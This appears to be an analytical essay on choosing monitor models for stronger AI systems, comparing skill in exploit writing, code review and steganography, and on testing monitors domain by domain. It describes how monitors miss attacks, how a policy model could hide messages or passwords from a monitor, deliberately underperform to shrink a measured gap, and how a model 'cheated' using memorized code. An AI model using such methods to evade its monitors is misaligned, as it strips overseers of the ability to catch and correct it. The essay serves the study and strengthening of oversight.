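In May 2026, a developer looking for a monitor for Mythos Preview could have made a reasonable case for Opus 4.8. R&D World reported that the two models tied at about 94% on graduate-level science questions and were within a point of each other on the US Mathematical Olympiad. Mythos Preview led 77.8% to 69.2% on a hard software test. Opus would probably have judged the HAWK attack correctly, because it could have run the code. On AES it would have had to work through the same long argument as the two researchers, and a monitor that took a month over each decision would be useless.

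The lattice result would probably have been even harder for the monitor to judge. In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted a statement in the official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, that the best known attacks made no use of the lattice's structure. A monitor that had learned this might have rejected the new algorithm for contradicting the literature. Running the Lean proofs would have shown it that the theorem was true, but it could still have badly overestimated the danger to real keys.

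Whether such mistakes matter depends on the monitor's job. A monitor meant to stop unauthorized attacks on ciphers could have flagged all of this work without understanding the mathematics, because the model was openly trying to break ciphers. A monitor would need much more skill to notice a weak setting in an ordinary code change or a false step in a proof like KINDI's.

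## Uneven skill in writing exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets somebody do something the program should prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change that removes it. Tests of AI models often report a single "cyber" score, which can combine three skills. Discovery is finding a vulnerability in a large codebase. Exploitation is turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Review is recognizing a vulnerability or an exploit in somebody else's code.

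A monitor's main job is review, which is similar to discovering flaws. But someone looking for flaws can search for weeks, skip confusing code and succeed by finding just one. A reviewer has to judge every change, usually within minutes, and flagging good code counts as a mistake.

### Exploitation and discovery in Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the two claims separately. Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a cyber version of its capabilities index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

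Most of the jump came in the last stages of an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every model could trigger the vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview went on to run code of its own choosing in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model with the same setup did so in any. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times, a lead of about 440 Elo. Some of that lead reflects general capability, since Opus 4.6 was an older and weaker model.

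The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much less clear, partly because the public benchmarks have become too easy. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organizations, and the count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. According to the startup AISLE, some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

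Epoch AI concludes that exploitation clearly improved, but that the practical gain in discovery is uncertain. Skills within a single domain can therefore improve unevenly. A developer who compared two models on Epoch's cyber index would mostly be comparing their skill at attacking. Only one of the index's benchmarks is explicitly about defense, and it tests writing rules for detecting attacks, not reviewing code.

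### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of a security task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The equivalent doubling time for software work in general is 4.2 months, so attack skill seems to have grown at about the same pace as programming skill.

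These estimates are uncertain at the top of the range. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they can't measure the limit of its ability. AISI timed experts on little more than a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited how much text the models could process, which lowers scores but makes them comparable over time.

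AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of a gap. Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no other model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI stresses that the networks were small and undefended, and that the models started with access to them.

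An earlier version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" 3 times in 10 and had never completed "Cooling Tower". A monitor could therefore fall further behind a policy model in one domain from one version of that model to the next, without a new release to prompt the developer to test again.

Solving "The Last Ones" soon stopped being exceptional. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had solved it by August 2026, one of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, solved it in 1 of 10 attempts.

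On December 1, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, a well-protected network with no deliberately planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended.

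An all-or-nothing result can make the difference in skill between two models look larger than it is. Suppose all 32 steps of an attack have to work. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the attack 72% of the time, while one with 95% reliability will complete it only 19% of the time. A monitor, however, may need to recognize only one step to catch the attack. If it had an independent 10% chance of noticing each step, it would catch 97% of complete attacks. In practice, a monitor that misunderstands one step will often misunderstand the next, so the true figure would be lower.

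### Security skill in models with similar overall scores

Mythos Preview was nearly tied with Claude Opus 4.8 in science and mathematics, and led by about 77 Elo on the hard software test. On CyScenarioBench, where a model has to carry out a complete multistage attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, a lead of 127 Elo. The gap in attack skill was therefore probably larger than one would expect from the other scores, although the benchmark has few scenarios and doesn't measure skill at review.

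A second comparison involves GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its security skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. If GPT-5.2 were monitoring GLM-5.2, a developer would think the two models well matched and might miss that the monitor was modestly weaker at security.

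That gap also depends on the kind of security work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise finds that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on short, specific tasks, but only matches the older Opus 4.5 on the cyber ranges. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck on the ranges because it lacked security skill or struggled to sustain a long plan.

Further training can quickly change which tasks a model is good at. KrASIA reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On a broad test of agents, the score rose only from 23.8% to 28.5%. Z.ai did not train GLM-5.3 specifically for security and describes the new skill as emergent. If that is right, developers can't rely on what they trained a model to do when they decide which domains to test.

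### Models as vulnerability reviewers

In code review tests, a model judges whether a piece of code is vulnerable. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), the leading general models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the samples that weren't vulnerable. Opus 4.7 called 64.7% of all samples vulnerable and Sonnet 4.6 called 68.7% vulnerable, while the published scores imply that about 52% were. A model specialized for defense did better, with a false alarm rate of 9.7% and an implied detection rate of about 84%. The paper argues for specialized models, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison.

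With the earlier mix of 50 bad changes in every 1,000, the reviewers would do roughly as follows. The table generously assumes that the general models catch everything:

| Reviewer | False alarm rate | Vulnerable changes flagged | Good changes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized model | 9.7% | 42 | 92 | 31% |
| General model, lowest rate | 15% | 50 | 143 | 26% |
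| General model, highest rate | 46% | 50 | 437 | 10% |

Small models also flag too much code as vulnerable. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested two models with 8 billion parameters on 2,740 samples of Java code, and both caught many vulnerabilities but also raised many false alarms. Weak monitors of mathematical proofs made the opposite mistake and approved almost everything, so a developer can't assume that a weak monitor will fail in the same direction in every domain. One possible reason for the difference is that asking a model to look for vulnerabilities biases it toward reporting them.

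Detection rates from these tests may also be too high. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model drew on memorized code in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of those runs, memory only supported a finding the model had already made. But a model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, which wouldn't work on a company's private code. Irregular has seen the same behavior in closed models.

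### Whether exploitation skill carries over to review

A direct test would score the same models on both exploitation and review and compare the rankings. Nobody appears to have published one, so the evidence is indirect.

The best reason to expect a connection is that a working exploit proves a vulnerability is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models. Without such a check, even a large group of reviewers can be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some told to look for objections, all endorsed a supposed vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, which a single practical test disproved.

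Mythos Preview also seems very good at reading code. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could see the source code. But XBOW rated it only "mediocre" at judging whether commands were safe, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. XBOW summarized the problem as "Technically right, practically wrong". This weakness is important because some monitors have to approve or refuse an agent's commands.

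Uneven skill can also favor the monitor, when a model is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 is better at code review, discovery and verification than at deeper exploitation. The ExploitBench results fit this, since models that couldn't build a complete exploit could still trigger every flaw. However, those models had the location of the flaw, which a monitor usually lacks, and in the Backdoor Code game extra general skill helped attackers far more than it helped monitors.

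Exploitation skill therefore probably helps with review when the monitor can run the code and try an attack. XBOW found that Mythos Preview did worse without access to the running system than without access to the source code. A monitor that only reads a proposed change would lose that benefit, and its exploitation score would poorly predict how much it catches.

### How fast exploitation skill spreads

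A lead in writing exploits may not last long. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and without human help. A webpage the model built could have stolen files from a visitor's computer. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, so it didn't have to find every flaw itself.

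*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that all six successful exploits relied on the same previously unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time and Mozilla has since fixed. The six successes are therefore not independent evidence of skill. Each exploit took between 12 and 48 hours. Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to produce a similar exploit for Chrome and failed, though it thinks a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

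In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI had earlier estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in security, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

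This helps a developer who replaces the monitor often, because a model that matches today's policy model at exploitation may soon be available. But the policy model will also improve. If the length of security tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, a monitor that stays 4 to 7 months behind will only be able to complete tasks about 36% to 55% as long as those the policy model can. The gap can also widen temporarily after a big jump in capability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 security challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, which is a gap of about 216 Elo.

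## Uneven skill in hiding and detecting messages in ordinary text

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as an email, so that nobody else knows it is there. Encryption hides the content of a message but not its existence. In the standard illustration of steganography, two prisoners are planning an escape, and a warden reads everything they send each other. He will put both in solitary confinement if he finds a code. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) traces this illustration to work by Simmons in 1983.

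A hidden message involves a sender, an intended reader and an observer. In AI monitoring, the sender would be the policy model and the observer would be the monitor. The intended reader could be another copy of the policy model, someone outside the company, or the same model reading its own notes later. Detecting hidden messages is a critical domain because a single undetected message could do serious harm, for example if a coding agent hid a password in a routine status report.

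A monitor can miss a hidden message because it lacks skill or because it lacks a secret that the sender and reader share, such as a key or a rule for turning the text back into the message. A monitor with exactly the same skills as the policy model could still fail for the second reason. Developers can get more skill by choosing a better monitor, but that wouldn't give them the secret.

### A limit on every observer

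The cryptographer Christian Cachin was the first to define secure steganography in terms of information theory, in 1998, according to Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*. Let $P_C$ be the distribution of ordinary texts and $P_S$ the distribution of texts that carry a hidden message. Cachin's definition limits the relative entropy between them:

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x) \ln \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)} \le \varepsilon$$

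The relative entropy is zero if ordinary messages and messages with something hidden have the same distribution. It grows as texts that are common among the ordinary messages become rarer among those with something hidden.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on total variation distance, which in turn limits balanced accuracy, as in the example of leaked personal data:

$$\text{TV}(P_C, P_S) \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2}}$$

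If *ε* is 0.02, the total variation distance is at most 0.1 and no observer can have a balanced accuracy above 55%. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate could catch at most 11% of the texts with hidden messages. These limits hold even for a monitor that knows both distributions perfectly and has unlimited computing time.

More text helps the monitor. Suppose it reads 25 independent texts and has to decide whether a sender is hiding something in all of them or none. The relative entropies add up to 0.5, so the limit on balanced accuracy rises to 75%. But if the relative entropy is exactly zero, the limit stays at 50% however many texts the monitor reads.

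Hopper and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, that no observer with limited computing time can do noticeably better than guessing at detecting a hidden message. They proved that this kind of steganography is possible if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist. In a later version of the paper, Hopper and colleagues showed that one-way functions are also necessary, as is the ability to draw samples of ordinary messages. They had earlier warned that this sampling would be the weakest point in practice, because their proof assumes the sender can do it perfectly.

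These results have some practical support. Yan and colleagues list four methods of hiding messages in text that leave a language model's distribution unchanged, so the relative entropy is zero. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), detectors trained to spot the output of one such method were right about half the time, no better than chance, and human judges also struggled.

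Some ways of hiding messages would therefore defeat even a monitor much more skilled than the policy model. A gap in skill between the two models in this domain explains only the failures that a more skilled monitor would avoid.

However, the zero-entropy methods need control of the software that picks each word from the language model's probabilities. A policy model that only writes replies wouldn't normally have this control, so it would have to hide messages through its own choice of words. That would probably disturb the distribution at least slightly, which would give a skilled monitor something to detect.

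### Comparing what two readers learn from a text

Cachin's definition is hard to apply to AI models because it requires knowing what ordinary text looks like. A model's normal reasoning varies with its training, and nobody has a sample of it that is certain to contain no hidden messages. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* by measuring how useful a text is to two different readers.

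One is the intended reader. The other is a trusted observer of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Each answers the same questions twice, once with the suspicious text and once without it. If *U* is a reader's accuracy, the usable information in the text is the improvement:

$$I = U_{\text{with text}} - U_{\text{without text}}$$

The steganographic gap is the intended reader's improvement minus the observer's. Dividing it by the intended reader's improvement gives a normalised version:

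$$\Delta = I_{\text{reader}} - I_{\text{observer}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{observer}}}{I_{\text{reader}}}$$

A normalised gap of 0 means the text helps both equally, and a gap of 1 means it is useless to the observer.

Anwar and colleagues trained versions of a model to work through a simple puzzle in private code words. The resulting text improved the intended reader's accuracy by 52 percentage points. An observer trained without code words improved by only about 4 points, which gave a normalised gap of 0.92. An observer that had learned half the code words improved by 37 points, which gave a gap of 0.29.

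With the monitor as the observer, this is a local gap in reading, measured in points of accuracy. It includes both the missing secret and any missing skill. In a test where the developer knows the rule, the two can be separated by also giving the rule to the monitor:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{I_{\text{reader}} - I_{\text{monitor with rule}}}_{\text{skill}} + \underbrace{I_{\text{monitor with rule}} - I_{\text{monitor}}}_{\text{secret}}$$

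The division isn't perfectly sharp, because a skilled monitor can work out a weak secret, though not a strong cryptographic key. When Anwar and colleagues made observers reason for longer about the text, the observers deciphered the code words more often and the gap shrank.

The measure also doesn't distinguish deliberate hiding from ordinary difficulty. An advanced proof might help a strong model but not a weak one, which would produce a positive gap with no hidden message. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several observers of different ability, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of hiding. Either cause is a problem for a developer choosing a monitor, because the policy model can use information that the monitor can't.

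A small gap isn't always reassuring, either. Suppose a text raises the policy model's accuracy from 60% to 90% and the monitor's from 20% to 70%. The monitor gains more, so the gap is −20 points, but it is still less accurate than the policy model. Anwar and colleagues saw negative gaps of this kind with a weaker observer.

The result also depends on which questions the readers are asked. In one test, a partly scrambled text had almost no gap when the readers had to solve the original problem, but a large one when they had to decide whether the writer had mentioned being tested. A developer who asked only about the original problem would have missed the large gap. The method would also miss a message whose effects appeared only after the test, and a policy model could deliberately do badly to make the gap look smaller.

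### How well models hide and read messages

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring skill alone. They gave three models the same 158 texts, each with a hidden message, and the same rule for recovering it. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4-mini is about 1,200 Elo points, although that figure depends heavily on Gemini's single failure.

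Some of this lead may not reflect skill. The rule didn't specify exactly how the message would appear in the text, and Gemini had written 153 of the 158 texts. It may have recognized its own habits, which would act as an accidental secret. Tailor and colleagues also didn't match the models on general capability, so the lead isn't a domain residual.

A follow-up with 72 texts helps show what the other two models lacked. With instructions on how to extract the hidden symbols, Claude Haiku recovered 57 messages, up from 5, so it had mostly lacked instructions. GPT-5.4-mini improved only from 16 to 30. When Tailor and colleagues gave it the correct symbols, it reconstructed all 72 messages, so its weakness was in extracting the symbols.

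Even Gemini didn't always read hidden messages accurately. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini gave the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, it gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It probably reads most of a message and guesses the rest.

Hiding a message that a model already has is much easier than hiding a chain of reasoning. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by trial and error. It learned to pass on given values almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps. When it had to compute the values as it wrote, its accuracy was still only 69% after 760 steps, compared with 50% for chance. Training on correct examples worked better, but models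 took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps to learn hidden reasoning as to learn hidden messages, and some never learned it.

The one exception was a repetitive task whose answers involve many arbitrary choices, where the same model learned hidden reasoning within about twenty steps. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models that could hide its reasoning on this task without extra training. It got the hidden problem right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any reasoning.

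*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) found the same contrast using only prompts. Hidden reasoning succeeded at most 11% of the time in any of 18 combinations of model and task, and in most of them it never did. But models could hide short sequences of numbers, and the newer of the 34 models in this test were often better at it. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5, though GPT-4.1 did better than the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often.

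Reasoning is hard to hide, so a policy model mostly has to leave long calculations where a monitor reading its reasoning can see them. This doesn't help the monitor catch a leaked password, because the model only has to pass the password on.

### How well monitors notice hidden messages

Decoding a hidden message with a known rule is a different skill from noticing, without the rule, that a message exists. Karpov tested the second skill with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor. When Opus 4.5 hid simple sequences with 97% accuracy, Sonnet saw only each text and the question it answered, and it caught about one text in a hundred. Sonnet could probably have read these messages if it had known the rule, since a short program that knows the rule can. It did better in the tests of hidden reasoning, where it usually caught the models that solved the hidden problem.

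Detection also varies greatly with the kind of message. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, built a detector and tested it on 104 examples of each of three kinds, at a setting that flagged only one of 104 ordinary texts. It caught 50% of the messages overall, but 100% of one kind, 49% of another and only 1% of the third. The messages it nearly always missed were at most four bits long, so they required few changes to the text. The kind it always caught left characters that a simple scanner can find.

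If hiding and detecting improved together, a copy of the policy model would be a good monitor. Anwar and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, then asked other models to extract a secret from the resulting text. Observers based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because they shared habits with the model that wrote the text. GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference.

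Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They trained a model to vary the tone of its loan application summaries according to the applicant's nationality. The model learned to do this, but afterwards neither it nor the original model could work out the nationality from the summaries.

The results from Tailor and colleagues don't support a simple link either. Under the harder of two rules for where each letter of the message had to go, Claude Haiku 4.5 hid the message correctly in 262 of 400 texts. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 17, mostly because its texts were too short. Yet GPT-5.4-mini was better at reading the messages in the 158 texts that both models read. This compares hiding with reading, and only for two small models.

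There is less evidence on detection than on hiding. Yan and colleagues reviewed 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 for detecting them, and described detection based on large language models as underexplored. UK AISI's list of open research problems includes finding theoretical limits on hidden messages in AI outputs and ways to prevent such messages.

Karpov's detection results come from a single monitor, so they can't show whether newer monitors are keeping up with newer senders. He suggests repeating the tests with monitors both weaker and stronger than the policy model, which would also help show how much of the failure comes from a lack of skill.

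## Finding a monitor's weak domains before relying on it

Researchers found the gaps in cryptography, exploit writing and hidden messages by testing those subjects separately. The argument against comparable monitors assumes that the people who approve a monitor rely on averages instead. That assumption is plainly false for policy models but closer to the truth for monitors.

### What developers report by domain

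Developers already set limits on policy models domain by domain, so a weak score in mathematics can't offset a dangerous one in biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The card also covers automated AI research in a separate assessment and gives results from four tests of attack skill.

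Developers report much less about their monitors. In April 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Mythos Preview that describes two monitors, both based on Claude Opus 4.6. These are some results for the one that reads prompts as well as outputs:

| Test set | Cases | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from an internal exercise | 5 | 100% |
| Real transcripts with reckless behavior or security risks | 7 | 71% |
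| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 20 | 87% |
| Successful hidden side tasks on a Linux system | 69 | 93% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | – | 1% |

The table groups test cases by source rather than by subject, so a monitor that caught almost nothing in cryptography could have produced the same results. Some of the sets are also very small. Catching five out of five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48%, and catching five out of seven with any rate from 29% to 96%.

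Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively test whether its monitor is more likely to miss some kinds of input. It also withheld some known weaknesses so that future models wouldn't learn about them from training data. That is a good reason not to publish a monitor's full profile, but without the profile outsiders can't tell how much a developer knows about its monitor's weaknesses.

By August, Anthropic was using Opus 4.8 as well as Opus 4.6 to monitor its internal traffic, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on that report. The traffic presumably included Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts on an exploit test, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. That is a gap of about 760 Elo, although the models were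 less than 3 points apart on Epoch AI's general index.

Anthropic published these results, so it knew about the gap. Relying on Opus 4.8 may still have been reasonable, because a monitor that can read the policy model's reasoning doesn't need to be able to write an exploit to see that the model is planning one. But the exploit test gives little idea of how many malicious code changes Opus 4.8 would miss, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published that figure.

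Reporting by domain can also correct a misleading overall score. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a blog post on that model's system card, reports that Opus 5 scores 162.1 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, against 161 for Fable 5. Yet Opus 5 is marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology and worse at combining exploits, partly because Anthropic chose not to train it on cyber tasks. On the index alone, Opus 5 would look like a well-matched monitor for Mythos 5.

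Averages are most likely to mislead an approver about domains that nobody tests separately. The Mythos 5.1 card has no section on cryptanalysis or detecting hidden messages.

Testing the monitor model alone isn't enough either, because it is part of a larger system. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because a later filter concentrated on other risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a simpler failure, where the filters were missing from one stream of traffic for eleven months. Testing how well the filters handled biology would not have revealed the gap.

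### How many test cases a domain needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a monitor is worse at catching bad cryptographic code than bad web code. If the true detection rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of bad outputs needed in each of the two conditions is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

$z_\alpha$ is 1.96 if the developer accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of finding a real one. Telling a detection rate of 70% from one of 90% then requires 7.85 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 60 cases per condition. Only the largest of the four test sets in the table above would be big enough.

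A developer who ran this test in 40 domains would expect two false findings. The usual correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of domains, which raises $z_\alpha$ to 3.23 and the number of cases needed per domain to about 125.

The cost therefore depends on how finely the developer divides the work. Morris and colleagues warn that too few categories can hide spikes and dips in ability, while too many become unwieldy. They mention one list of 232 work activities and another of about 14,000 skills, which would require the following numbers of cases:

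| Domains | Cases per domain | Total per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 125 | 5,000 |
| 232 | 155 | 36,000 |
| 14,000 | 225 | 3.2 million |

If an expert needs an hour to write and check each case, 5,000 cases would take one person about two and a half years. Measuring the false alarm rate also requires good outputs.

But a developer who can name the critical domains doesn't need to test everything to this standard. With three domains, the correction raises the requirement only to about 80 cases each, or 240 in total, which any large AI company could manage.

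Very bad failures also take few cases to find. Suppose the developer tests ten bad outputs in each of 40 domains, or 400 in total, and investigates any domain where the monitor catches five or fewer. This test would almost certainly flag a domain with a true detection rate of 10%, so it would expose the near-total failure in cryptography imagined earlier. If the true rate were 90% everywhere, the chance of any false alert across the 40 domains would be only about 6%. However, the test would usually miss a moderate weakness, since it would flag a domain with a 70% detection rate only 15% of the time.

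Choosing the cases well can reduce the number further. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) proposes selecting questions to suit the model under test. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, a question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides about five times as much information about its ability as an equally discriminating question that it has a 95% chance of answering correctly. Test cases with obvious faults therefore usually reveal little about a strong monitor. To select cases this way, the developer needs to know roughly how hard each one is beforehand.

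### Ability profiles

A monitor's detection rate applies only to the kinds of bad output it was tested on. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, April 1, 2026) describes a way to predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't tried.

The ADeLe method rates tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a person. GPT-4o used written descriptions and examples to give each task a level on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

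In a 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To measure one ability, they kept only the questions that demanded at least as much of it as of any other, then plotted each model's success rate at each level of demand. They defined a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 in natural science.

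That figure depends much less on the mix of questions than an average does. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If the test had contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, its score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. A high score in one subject may only mean that its questions were easy, so a chart of accuracy by subject isn't an ability profile. Unlike a profile from principal component analysis, a model's ADeLe profile doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested. A developer could therefore compare an old monitor with a new policy model without recalculating the monitor's profile.

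The researchers trained a simple classifier for each model to predict from a question's demand levels whether the model would answer it correctly. The classifiers' AUC averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A model's average accuracy gives every question the same predicted chance of success, so its AUC is 0.5.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the result as roughly 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, which may be too generous. In the preprint, those two models had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks and about 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones, so the 88% may be an AUC from familiar tasks rather than a share of correct predictions.

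A developer could draw such a profile for both the policy model and the monitor, then rate the job that the monitor has to do. Suppose the job is reviewing a change to encryption code (the numbers are invented):

| Ability | Policy model | Monitor | Local gap | Level the job demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Formal sciences | 5.8 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Identifying relevant information | 5.0 | 5.3 | −0.3 | 4 |
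| Social sciences | 4.2 | 5.3 | −1.1 | 0 |

The averages are almost equal, at 5.15 and 5.13. But the job requires level 5 in formal sciences, which is above the monitor's ability and below the policy model's, so the monitor will probably fail more often than it succeeds. The monitor's lead in social sciences doesn't help, because the job requires no social science.

The existing scales are too broad to find many of the gaps that matter. "Formal sciences" covers mathematics, logic, statistics and computer science, so a monitor that is excellent at databases and poor at cryptography could still get a decent score. To find that weakness, the developer would have to write a separate scale for cryptography and collect questions for it. The profile also measures how well a model answers questions, not how well it checks somebody else's work.

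ADeLe is also least reliable for reasoning models, the kind that developers would now use. On new benchmarks, its AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, more than for most others. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of the questions right. Two much stronger models might both score near the top of every scale.

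Writing harder questions would help only if their difficulty can be rated correctly. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found that language models struggled to recognize hard questions on a reading and writing test, and that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. The study didn't test ADeLe's more detailed scales. But if an automatic rater made the same mistake on those scales, it would group hard questions with moderate ones, making it harder to see a gap that appears only on the hardest work.

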